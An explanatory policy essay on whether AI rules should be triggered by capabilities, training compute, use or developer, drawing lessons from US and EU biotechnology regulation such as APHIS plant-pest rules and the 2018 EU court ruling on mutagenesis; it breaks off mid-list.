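# Regulating AI by capabilities, uses or training process, with lessons from biotechnology

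## What a rule can attach to: capabilities, training process, use or developer

Governments that regulate a new technology have to state what the rules cover. For artificial intelligence, the four main options are what a system can do, how its developer trained it, what people use it for, and which company built it. Biotechnology regulation has involved a similar argument since the 1980s over whether to regulate the finished plant or the genetic technique used to make it, and some people who work on AI rules now look to that record for guidance.

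Two AI models could score the same on every test of ability even though one developer used ten times as much computation for training as the other. People who worry about what the models might do will probably want the law to treat them alike. But a regulator who has to decide before either model exists can't test their abilities and can only compare the plans for training them, which differ by a factor of ten in computation.

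Such pairs are plausible. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. The amount of computation that went into each model is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the difference.

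### Triggers and duties

A trigger is the property that brings a thing under a law, and a duty is what the law then requires, such as a report to the government or a safety test. The two are separate choices. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for one trigger but endorse no particular duties, since the same trigger could come with light or heavy ones. Triggers and duties are easily confused. For example, someone who thinks mandatory testing is too expensive may attack the trigger when a cheaper duty would address the objection.

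The choices made in designing a rule constrain each other. Heim and Koessler divide the design into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require above it. They advise pairing a crude metric with inexpensive requirements that a regulator can later lift, and reserving expensive, lasting requirements for metrics that track the risk more closely.

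A process-based rule applies to a product because of how it was made. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts by default as having "high-impact capabilities". Developers can estimate that number before training, because they budget large training runs carefully, and can confirm it afterwards.

A product-based rule is triggered by a property of the finished product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, gives the example of a threshold on how well a model identifies software vulnerabilities. It compares this to the American limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory checks by testing the product itself. A developer can forecast an AI model's test score, but can't test the model until it has been trained.

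A use-based rule applies to AI used for a particular purpose or in a particular setting. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) mentions an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring. The time to check compliance is at deployment, when an employer uses a system on job applications. The law would not cover the same model when it is used to draft a newsletter.

Finally, an entity-based rule has its trigger in the company. California reserves some duties for a "large frontier developer", which according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page means a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anyone with access to the accounts can check this at any time, whether or not a training run is under way. (The Californian trigger is really a mixture, since a company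 must first have trained, or begun to train, a sufficiently large model.)

Whether a rule treats the two equally capable models alike therefore depends on its trigger. A capability test does. A compute threshold separates them if it falls between their training compute totals. A use-based rule separates them only if people give them different work, and an entity-based rule treats them according to who developed each one.

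The timing of the check matters because developers can't be held to a duty before anyone knows it applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of training data, where it is hard to demand careful handling from a developer who learns only after deployment that the rule covers the model. A test of the finished model also comes too late to trigger security requirements if the worry is that thieves will copy a powerful model during training. This timing problem is probably the best argument for process-based rules, and it holds even if training computation is not a very good measure of danger.

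It also matters who checks whether a rule applies. Cloud companies can confirm how much computation a customer bought without seeing the customer's data or designs, and outside testers can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model. The California working group says experience with an earlier AI policy in New York suggests that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

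### Proxies, hazards and risks

The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* briefing describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Yet the Act's default test is a count of operations, a measurable proxy for the capabilities lawmakers care about.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critical of compute thresholds, note that the law uses proxies all the time, so relying on a proxy is not in itself a reason to reject a rule. A proxy should be judged by how often it is wrong, and it can be wrong in two ways. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches things that do not pose the risk, and under-inclusive when it misses things that do. For example, a compute threshold could catch a huge model with no dangerous skill and miss a small one that is good at writing malware. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better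 proxy can reduce both.

Heim and Koessler link training computation to risk through a chain, and errors can enter at several points. More computation goes with lower loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to go with greater risk. Researchers have documented the first link in detail, as scaling laws. The later links are looser, since some abilities appear to jump suddenly as loss falls, and a few have got worse before they got better. Because every link is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call training computation a "very crude proxy for risk". They still defend it as a first filter, because better measures are harder to take and arrive later. They add that a computation threshold is hard to evade. A developer who cuts computation to stay under it will, with the same methods, get a weaker model.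 With a benchmark threshold, a developer might lower the score without making the model much less capable.

Other triggers have the same weakness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a threshold based on headcount could miss a small but important AI developer while covering a large established firm that is only trying out AI.

Another question is whether a trigger should track hazard or risk. Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz discuss this distinction, which comes from the regulation of gene editing, in *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast series. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, defines a hazard as something that can go wrong, such as an edit that changes the wrong part of the DNA. Risk combines the hazard with how likely and how serious the harm is in a given use. The same edit matters far more in a patient, who will carry it for life, than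 in a familiar organism that never leaves the laboratory.

The distinction between hazard and risk also applies fairly well to AI. A model's ability to find security holes in software is a hazard. The risk is low when a company runs the model on its own code and higher when an anonymous customer runs it on somebody else's. It also depends on how many people want to attack and how well their targets can cope. A capability trigger therefore responds to hazards, while a use-based trigger tracks risk more closely.

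Curl and Rozenshtein observe that rules applied near the point of use can be precise, but only if somebody can watch the use, which is difficult at scale. Rules applied earlier, to chips or data for instance, are blunter but require less knowledge. Which is better depends partly on the harm. Sexual images of children are harmful in any setting, while a fabricated picture of a politician may be disinformation or satire depending on how it circulates. Some dangers, such as the theft of a developer's secret methods, arise before any customer uses the system, so a purely use-based law would address them late or never.

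### Four ways to change a plant

Farmers and breeders have used conventional breeding for thousands of years, crossing plants and keeping the best offspring. A cross shuffles the genes of both parents, so a breeder who wants one trait from a wild relative also gets many other genes and spends several generations removing the unwanted ones. Since the 1920s, scientists have also used random mutagenesis, in which they expose seeds or cuttings to radiation or chemicals to cause random changes in the DNA, then grow the survivors and keep the few with a useful change. The Rio Red grapefruit came from an irradiation programme. A plant kept for one useful change usually carries others that nobody has looked for.

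Transgenic modification, which scientists first achieved in plants in the early 1980s, adds genetic material from a species the plant could not be crossed with. Some maize, for example, makes its own insecticide using a gene from a soil bacterium. With the older methods, scientists choose the gene but not where it lands. With gene editing, a tool such as CRISPR cuts the DNA at a chosen point, and the cell's repair of the cut can delete or alter a few letters. Charo, in the conversation with Sullivan and colleagues, repeats the common comparison of gene editing to a word processor. The edited plant may contain no foreign DNA and may be identical, at the edited spot, to one that random mutagenesis could have produced. Scientists can also use editing to insert a foreign gene, which makes the plant transgenic. Plant scientists have made plants tolerant to weedkillers by random mutagenesis, by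 adding a gene and by editing. A lawmaker deciding whether to regulate those plants differently faces much the same question as one considering two equally capable AI models that were trained differently.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. A simple formula gives a good estimate for a typical language model.

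The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. For each token the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much, so four more. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out this reasoning, which gives:

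training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table adds two larger models and compares all three with the main thresholds in current law, which are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in several American measures.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
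|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | below | below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | above | below |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | above | above |

The two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26, are a factor of ten apart. So if two equally capable models differ tenfold in training compute, and the smaller figure is between 10^24 and 10^26, one of the thresholds will fall between them.

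The formula is approximate, but the error is small in ordinary cases. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model close in size to the second row, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. "Mixture of experts" models are a larger problem because they process each token with only some of their parameters, and only those active parameters count. If the trillion-parameter model in the last row activated 50 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

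One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed actually achieved. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full theoretical speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 chips. It would take more in practice, because training reaches perhaps 20% to 60% of top speed. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulators because developers need not reveal a model's design.

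Deciding which computation to count is harder than measuring it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. An error of that size could bring the third model in the table under 10^26. The Commission's annex on this accounting also covers distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Providers need not count the compute used to train the stronger model towards the new model's total, but they must count the compute used to generate the outputs, unless those outputs are publicly accessible. A distilled model can therefore gain considerable ability from the stronger model with a fraction of the recorded compute, which is one simple way the pair of models described at the beginning could arise.

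The formula also omits inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a request. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the same model often does better when it has longer to work on a problem. Its capabilities then increase while its training compute stays fixed.

### From plants to models

The technique used to alter a plant seems to correspond to the training of a model, the plant's trait to the model's capability, and the plant's release into the environment to the model's deployment. Daniel Kluttz, who runs Microsoft's programme on sensitive uses of AI, makes part of this comparison in the podcast with Sullivan and colleagues. After Charo describes a system that regulates the applications of gene editing, Kluttz says that how people apply general-purpose AI is also what really matters. Microsoft sells such AI and would be directly subject to a rule on models, so Kluttz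 has an interest in the question.

If this hypothesis is right, a compute threshold should face the same difficulties as technique-based rules for plants, and a capability test the same difficulties as trait-based ones. Whether the correspondence holds depends on the details of the laws in both fields. The American regime for plants is the oldest.

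## The United States since 1986: a policy on products, applied through process

American rules on engineered organisms began with a technique for joining DNA from different organisms, which biologists developed in the early 1970s. They called the result recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that laboratories should match containment to the estimated danger of each experiment and postpone a few kinds of experiment.

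The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines covered only recombinant DNA, so a laboratory that altered the same bacterium with chemicals or radiation did not have to follow them. They were binding on institutions that took NIH money, while companies complied voluntarily. The precautions required for recombinant DNA work varied with the hazard of the organism and the experiment, with four levels of physical containment.

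The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as experiments continued without the accidents people had feared. But in 1984 a federal judge halted a planned outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, because the NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. By then companies wanted to sell engineered organisms, and a research funder's guidelines were a poor basis for deciding whether to let them.

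### Three principles and three agencies

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposed a Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in 1984 and finalised it in June 1986. Its three tenets were that policy would concern the products of genetic modification, not the process that made them; that regulation would have to be based on risks that scientists could verify; and that existing laws were enough to regulate engineered products, because these lie on a continuum with familiar ones.

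Congress therefore passed no biotechnology statute, and three existing regulators divided the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those a plant makes for itself, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety of food and animal feed. A single crop, such as maize that makes its own insecticide, can fall under all three.

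In 1992 the White House issued a second statement, usually called the scope document, on how agencies should use the discretion their statutes gave them. It said oversight "should be based on the risk posed by the introduction" of an organism, regardless of the technique used to modify it. This was a clear commitment to product-based rules, but the document could only guide how agencies applied their existing statutes, which dealt with other matters.

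### How old laws brought technique back

None of the older laws mentioned engineered organisms. To use them, an agency had to classify an engineered organism as a plant pest, a pesticide, a chemical or a drug, and it often did so based on the technique used to make it. In *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, similarly blames the American "patchwork" on agencies' reliance on statutes not written for biotechnology.

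| Agency | Subject of the older law | What the agency brings under it | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA | Plant pests | Engineered organisms made with plant-pest DNA | The same trait from breeding, or from engineering without such DNA |
| EPA | Pesticides | A plant's own pest-killing substance, if engineering put it there | The same kind of defence from ordinary breeding |
| EPA | New chemicals | Microbes that combine DNA from different genera | Microbes altered within one genus |
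| FDA | Animal drugs | Altered DNA in an animal | The same change arising through breeding |
| FDA | Food | Food from engineered plants, through voluntary consultation | Nothing, since one safety standard applies to all food |

The principle that existing laws would suffice thus undermined the principle that technique would not matter. For microbes, the two conflicted from the start. According to EPA's *Microbial Products of Biotechnology*, the 1986 policy itself classed microbes that combine genetic material from different genera as new chemicals, and the EPA based its 1997 rule on that classification. The FDA's handling of food from plants comes closest to the stated policy.

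The boundaries have moved a little since. In 2023 the EPA exempted some low-risk plant-made pesticides that developers create with newer techniques.

### The plant-pest trigger

The USDA regulates engineered plants through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The law APHIS enforces defines a plant pest as an organism that can injure, damage or cause disease in plants. Maize isn't one, but in 1987 APHIS brought most engineered crops under its rules by treating a plant as a pest if its makers had used a pest to create it. *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the replacement for these rules, recounts the history in detail.

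The approach worked because of how scientists engineered plants at the time. *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium, causes tumours on plants by inserting some of its DNA into their cells. Scientists remove the tumour-causing genes, add the gene they want and let the bacterium deliver it. Since *Agrobacterium* is a plant pest, almost every crop made with it became a "regulated article" under the rules. Yet the finished plant doesn't contain the disease-causing genes, so the use of the bacterium is poor evidence that the plant will harm other plants.

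According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), an engineered organism is a regulated article under the current rules if the donor, recipient or vector of the DNA is a plant pest. APHIS can also regulate an engineered organism that it has other reason to believe is a pest. The developer needs a permit to import a regulated article, move it between states or grow it outdoors, but can use a quicker notification procedure if the organism meets certain criteria. To sell the crop freely, the developer petitions for "nonregulated status" and must show that the crop does not pose a plant-pest risk. APHIS then compares the modified plant with its unmodified counterpart, so its decision depends on the plant's properties, even though the technique used to make the plant triggered the review.

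Developers could avoid these rules by engineering a plant without using a plant pest. In 2011 APHIS told Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, that its Kentucky bluegrass was not a regulated article. The grass was transgenic, with an added gene that let it tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate. But Scotts had fired the DNA into the cells on tiny metal particles instead of using *Agrobacterium*, which is a plant pest, and none of the DNA came from a plant pest. A hardy grass that spreads by pollen and resists a common weedkiller is arguably a better candidate for review than most engineered maize.

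The best-known case is the white button mushroom, which turns brown when cut or bruised because of an enzyme called polyphenol oxidase. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete a few letters of DNA in one of the mushroom's six genes for the enzyme, which cut the enzyme's activity by about 30%. In October 2015 he asked APHIS whether the result was a regulated article. The button mushroom is not a plant pest. Yang had only deleted DNA, and the finished mushroom contained no introduced genetic material, from a pest or any other organism. APHIS had no other reason to think it was a pest, so in April 2016 it replied that its rules did not apply.

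A Canadian company, Okanagan Specialty Fruits, had meanwhile used *Agrobacterium* to make an apple that doesn't brown, by silencing genes for the same enzyme. The company petitioned APHIS in 2010, and APHIS granted the apple nonregulated status in February 2015. The two foods have much the same trait for much the same reason, and neither seems likely to harm anybody's crops. Yet the apple took nearly five years to clear APHIS, while the other food took less than six months.

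The rule let the mushroom through because of the source of any inserted DNA, not because the edit was low-risk. It would also have let through a riskier edit made in the same way, unless APHIS had found a separate reason to suspect a pest. Some people concluded that gene editing had escaped regulation through a loophole, and others that the system was working because a harmless mushroom had avoided a pointless review, but both interpretations give the rule too much credit.

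### Altered animals as drugs

Under American law, drugs include articles, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The FDA reasons that altered DNA in an animal fits this definition, so a developer needs approval for the alteration much as it would for a new veterinary medicine. The agency calls such a change an "intentional genomic alteration", which FDA's *Q&A for Consumers on Intentional Genomic Alterations in Animals* defines as one made with "modern molecular technologies". This trigger is based on process, and it is broad enough to cover a small deletion as well as a gene from another species.

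An application has seven technical sections, including descriptions of the altered DNA and how the developer introduced it, data on the animal's health, evidence that the change is stable over generations, an assessment of food safety and environmental effects, and proof that the alteration does what the developer claims.

By May 2025 the FDA had approved only three such animals for food, although American farmers have been able to grow engineered crops since the mid-1990s. The first was the AquAdvantage salmon, approved on 19 November 2015, which grows faster because it has a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species. The second was the GalSafe pig, approved on 14 December 2020, which lacks a sugar that causes some people's allergy to red meat. The third, approved in spring 2025, was a pig that the British company Genus had edited to resist a virus that kills piglets, as Genetic Literacy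 Project's *CRISPR pig joins a shortlist of genetically modified animals* (2025) reports.

The FDA does not always require an application. In March 2022 it reviewed the risks of beef cattle that a developer had edited to have short, slick coats, which help them cope with heat. Some conventional breeds naturally carry equivalent mutations. The agency used "enforcement discretion", meaning it would not expect the developer to apply for approval. It had earlier done the same for aquarium fish that glow under ultraviolet light.

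The cattle support both sides of the argument. A rancher who got the same coat by crossing breeds would have had no obligations to the FDA, so similar products were treated differently. But these cattle faced only a risk review, which is far less than full approval. The FDA reduced the burden of a broad trigger by requiring less of the developers it covered. It has since set out this risk-based approach to heritable alterations in guidance of May 2024, and a companion document of January 2025 covers the approval process.

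### The 2020 rule for plants

APHIS spent 16 years trying to replace its plant-pest trigger. It announced the effort in 2004 and in 2008 proposed to consider whether an engineered plant might become a noxious weed as well as whether it was a pest. It received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. In January 2017 it tried again, and described its own definition of an engineered organism as both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It withdrew that proposal ten months later. The third attempt became final in May 2020 as the SECURE rule, the first comprehensive revision of the regulations since 1987.

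APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* describes the change as a focus on an organism's properties in place of the method used to produce it. The main exemption was for plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. A plant qualified if it had a single change of one of these kinds:

- a change, usually a deletion, that results when the cell repairs a cut in its DNA without a template from the scientist
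- a swap of one DNA letter for another at a chosen place
- a gene or gene variant that already exists among plants it could breed with

Yang's deletion would have fitted the first description. APHIS could add to the list later. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, and could ask APHIS for a letter of confirmation.

Other engineered plants went through a new screening, in which APHIS looked at the combination of plant, trait and "mechanism of action", the biochemical route by which the gene produces the trait. Once APHIS had cleared a combination, other plants with the same combination were exempt too. Under the older system, each separate insertion of a gene into a plant line, called a "transformation event", needs its own petition. According to the Congressional Research Service, the USDA reported that the 2020 process shortened certain reviews to an average of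 about 41 days and that small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that the rule would let most engineered and edited plants "escape any oversight". The National Grain and Feed Association, whose members trade crops, worried that the rule gave buyers too little transparency and could disrupt exports. Groups representing farmers, food-safety campaigners and environmentalists sued.

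### Why the court struck it down

On 2 December 2024 the federal court for the Northern District of California vacated the whole rule and sent it back to APHIS. The court held that APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give adequate reasons for what they do. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond writes in *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* that one failing was that APHIS had not examined conflicting evidence about the exemption for changes that breeding could achieve. The firm notes that APHIS had already exempted at least 99 plants.

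The court also traced in its order how APHIS changed its position on weeds. In 2008 the agency said it needed its noxious-weed powers to evaluate engineered plants properly. In 2017 it said looking only at plant-pest risk was "not sufficient", and that advances in engineering had made it more urgent to consider weeds. In 2020 it saw no basis for an overhaul. The 2017 proposal would also have kept some oversight, under separate regulations, of exempt plants that might pose a pest risk, but the 2020 rule dropped this.

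An agency can still lawfully adopt a product-based rule, but it has to explain, using the evidence before it, why the excluded plants are safe enough to exclude. This can be difficult, because showing that breeding could have produced a plant doesn't establish that the plant is harmless. Breeders can produce weeds and toxic potatoes too. APHIS itself conceded in 2017 that the plants it planned to exempt were not free of risk.

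### The position in late 2026

The ruling restored the regulations that had applied before May 2020, including the definition APHIS had called both too wide and too narrow. It was not retroactive, so earlier exemptions and permits remain valid. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency restarted permits and "Am I Regulated?" enquiries like Yang's in January 2025, notifications in February and petitions in March. A new edited plant can still avoid regulation if, like the mushroom, it contains no plant-pest DNA, but the exemption once again depends on the source of the DNA.

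APHIS has since narrowed its reviews without changing the regulations. In July 2025 it announced that it would end its review of a petition once it found the plant unlikely to pose more pest risk than its comparator (APHIS, 2025). It reasons that such a plant is not a plant pest, so the agency has no jurisdiction over it.

APHIS is again acting on petitions under the old system. On 28 August 2026 it deregulated an American chestnut that scientists in New York had engineered to tolerate blight, a fungal disease that killed billions of the trees in the twentieth century (Bergeson and Hutton 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). The scientists had first petitioned in 2020. On 9 November the agency announced a petition from the seed company Pioneer for maize that makes a protein toxic to certain caterpillars (Bergeson and Hutton 2026,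 *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). In its draft assessment, APHIS found the maize unlikely to increase plant-pest risk.

A pending rule might exempt products like Pioneer's maize from USDA review. The White House budget office received an interim final rule from APHIS on 8 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). The government's published agenda describes exemptions for plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates and for products that the USDA has reviewed and released. APHIS does not appear to have published the rule by early December.

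The USDA is considering a larger change. In May 2026 it asked the public whether engineered organisms differ from conventional ones in plant-pest risk and, if not, whether APHIS should keep distinguishing between them. It suggested that its general plant-pest regulations, which have no special category for engineering, might replace the ones on engineered organisms. The department said that decades of evaluations had revealed no materially different risks. The comment period closed in June.

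### Henry Miller's case against process triggers

Henry Miller, a physician and the first director of the FDA's Office of Biotechnology, has argued for decades that American agencies ignored the 1986 policy. He makes this case in *Give Genetic Engineering Some Breathing Room*, an essay published in *Issues in Science and Technology* before the 2020 rule. He argues that the function of a gene and the nature of the plant that receives it are what matter. A rule that singles out the most precise techniques gives the heaviest scrutiny to the plants whose makers know most about what they changed.

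Miller has good support on the science. The National Research Council, part of the American national academies, concluded in 1989 that the same physical and biological laws govern organisms modified by new and old methods, and that molecular methods make the results easier to predict. In 2000 it said that risk assessments should focus on an organism's properties, not the process that produced it. But this second finding is about how to assess a plant, and Miller uses it to argue against rules on which plants must be assessed. APHIS could accept the finding and keep its trigger for review, because its reviews already compare the finished plant with an unmodified one.

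Miller also points to the safety record, writing that people in North America had eaten more than three trillion servings of food with engineered ingredients without "a single confirmed tummy ache". This is strong evidence about the crops people have grown, most of which tolerate weedkillers or resist insects. It's weaker evidence about plants with more complicated changes, and about what would have happened without any review.

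His claim that there has been no documented disruption of an ecosystem is more doubtful, because weeds have evolved resistance to glyphosate in many places where farmers sprayed it year after year on tolerant crops. But this is weak support for regulating by process, since the problem comes from the trait and how farmers use it. A tolerant plant made by random mutagenesis can cause the same problem, and the rules on genetic engineering don't cover it.

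Miller cites an average cost of $136 million to bring a new engineered trait to market between 2008 and 2012, including discovery and development as well as regulation. Phillips McDougall, the consultancy that produced the figure for the industry, put regulatory testing and registration at about $35 million, including approvals in several countries. A large seed company can absorb such a sum, but it would probably stop someone who wanted to sell a better lettuce.

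The evidence from smaller crops fits that explanation. Miller reports a 2010 survey by Jaime Miller and Kent Bradford of the University of California, Davis, who found 313 publications on engineered fruits, vegetables, nuts and ornamental plants, covering 46 species. Only four of those crops had been grown commercially in the United States, and no regulator anywhere had approved a new one since 2000. Small markets, patents and wary supermarkets would also put off investors, but the large share of smaller firms among applicants under the 2020 rule suggests that regulation was part of the cause.

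Miller's figures on delay don't fully support his argument. From January 2010 to June 2013, decisions took an average of 1,210 days in the United States, 771 in Canada and 372 in Brazil. Canada's trigger for review is the novelty of the plant, whatever technique produced it. But Brazil, the fastest of the three, had a process-based rule, since its biosafety law applies to organisms made by genetic engineering. American reviews took about six months in the 1990s under the same basic trigger. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from what agencies do once a review begins, and a government could shorten that without changing the trigger.

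Miller's complaint that similar products are treated differently still holds. The apple and the mushroom are a clear example, and the EPA's rules on plant-made pesticides provide others. But the same trigger let the weedkiller-tolerant bluegrass through without review. A rule that followed risk more closely would probably mean less review for most engineered crops and more for a few plants that now get none. Miller writes much more about reducing review than about adding it.

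### The case for looking at technique

In a 2016 commentary in *Nature*, *Reboot the debate on genetic engineering*, Jennifer Kuzma, a scholar of biotechnology policy at North Carolina State University, argued that the fight over whether to regulate by process or by product had become an obstacle to better rules. She and others who think process should play some role in regulation make several points that Miller's evidence does not refute.

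One reason to regulate by process is that a new technique can be a sign that nobody yet knows which risks to look for. At Asilomar, scientists could not have listed the dangerous traits, because they had not made the organisms, but they did know which experiments used recombinant DNA. APHIS used a version of this argument when it proposed the 2020 rule. It expected future modifications to be more complex and less familiar, so it reserved full review for them, as National Law Review's *APHIS Proposes Revised Regulatory Framework* explains. It cited a 2017 report from the National Academies, which noted that unfamiliar products may have few existing organisms to compare them with.

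Technique can also cause unintended changes that a developer misses. Recombinetics edited dairy cattle so that they would not grow horns, and believed that the animals contained only the intended change. In 2019 FDA scientists reported that the animals' genome also contained bacterial DNA from the editing process, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Nobody has shown that it did any harm. But someone looking only at the trait would have seen a healthy animal without horns, and would have had reason to look further only if they knew how the company had made it. The counterargument is that random mutagenesis leaves many more unintended changes, and regulators don't ask about those.

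The argument from novelty should weaken as people gain experience. The NIH loosened its guidelines within a few years. APHIS added exemptions and quicker procedures from 1988, but took 33 years to revise its trigger and then lost the revision in court. A process-based rule can be a sensible response to ignorance and still remain in force decades after the ignorance has ended, because the agency has to justify each relaxation and opponents can sue over it.

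Public trust is another reason to care about technique. Many people want to know whether their food is genetically engineered even if they accept that it's safe to eat, and Kuzma considers such values a legitimate part of the decision. Foreign buyers care too. In 2006 export markets closed after traces of an unapproved engineered rice turned up in the American harvest, although regulators saw no danger to health. Bayer, which owned the rice, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Such incidents led APHIS to draw up tighter controls in 2007, and Congress told it to act on them the following year.

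The rice case shows that the technique used to produce a crop can greatly affect people's livelihoods even when it makes no difference to safety. But the case is mostly a reason to keep records, separate crops and label food, so that buyers can choose. Congress did require labels on bioengineered food in 2016. There is much weaker evidence that a plant-pest review makes anyone trust food more, since few shoppers have heard of it.

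The strongest argument for regulating by process is that product and process overlap. The EPA's trigger for microbes, which sounds like a rule about process, is whether an organism contains DNA from two genera, and a laboratory can check that by sequencing the finished organism. APHIS presented its 2020 plant rule as product-based, but the rule applied only to genetically engineered plants, and exemptions depended on whether a different process could have made them.

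## The European Union, from rules on technique to criteria for the finished plant

In 1990, European lawmakers made technique the trigger for regulation and, unlike the American agencies, did so openly. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) defined a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has changed in a way that "does not occur naturally" through mating or the ordinary reshuffling of genes. The organism's traits play no part in this definition. A disease-resistant plant is a GMO if somebody inserted the resistance gene, but not if a breeder introduced the same gene by crossing.

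The directive's annexes sorted techniques into three groups:

- techniques that produce GMOs, such as recombinant DNA methods, injecting DNA into cells, and fusing cells in ways that do not happen in nature
- techniques that do not count as genetic modification, such as in vitro fertilisation
- techniques that do count as genetic modification but whose products are exempt, namely mutagenesis and some kinds of plant cell fusion

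The directive exempted mutagenesis because people had long experience with it, even though random mutagenesis is imprecise. The preamble refers to techniques with "a long safety record", and biosafety.be's *Biosafety worldwide*, a history from the Belgian public health institute Sciensano, explains that this covered plants exposed to radiation or chemicals. The idea goes back to the European Commission's 1988 proposal, according to Inf'OGM (2018), a French group that follows GMO policy.

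The exemption for cell fusion had a different basis, since it applied only where traditional breeding could also produce the resulting organism. European lawmakers applied much the same test to edited plants 36 years later.

A developer who wanted to release a GMO had to submit a dossier with an environmental risk assessment, wait for the national authority's consent, and start with small trials before moving to larger ones. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001) replaced these rules but kept the definition and the exemption for mutagenesis almost unchanged. It added traceability, monitoring after a GMO goes on sale, and a time limit on the first consent. Developers therefore had a lot to gain if "mutagenesis" included methods that scientists had barely begun to develop when the directive passed.

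### Case C-528/16

In March 2015 the Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the French exemption for mutagenesis and stop farmers growing herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape bred that way. They argued that such crops lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and that the newer methods might cause unintended mutations. The French government replied that any harm came from how farmers grew the crops, and that targeted mutations resemble spontaneous ones. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive meant.

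On 25 July 2018, in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union first held that plants produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, because radiation, chemicals and genetic engineering all alter DNA in a way that does not occur naturally. The directive also lists mutagenesis as a technique of "genetic modification", even though it exempts it. By this reasoning, the irradiated Rio Red grapefruit is a GMO in European law, although an exempt one.

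The harder question was how far the exemption reached. The annex just says "mutagenesis", without qualification, and the court's adviser, the Advocate General, had concluded in January 2018 that the preamble's remark about safety records did not limit it. The court disagreed, for these reasons:

1. Courts should interpret an exception to a protective rule strictly.
2. The word "mutagenesis" alone doesn't settle which methods lawmakers meant, so the preamble is needed to interpret it.
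3. The preamble refers to techniques in conventional use with a long safety record, and methods that had mostly developed since 2001 had no such record.
4. The risks of the newer methods "might prove to be similar" to those of transgenic plants. Direct changes to DNA can have the same effects as a foreign gene, and the new methods can produce new varieties much faster and in much larger numbers than random mutagenesis.
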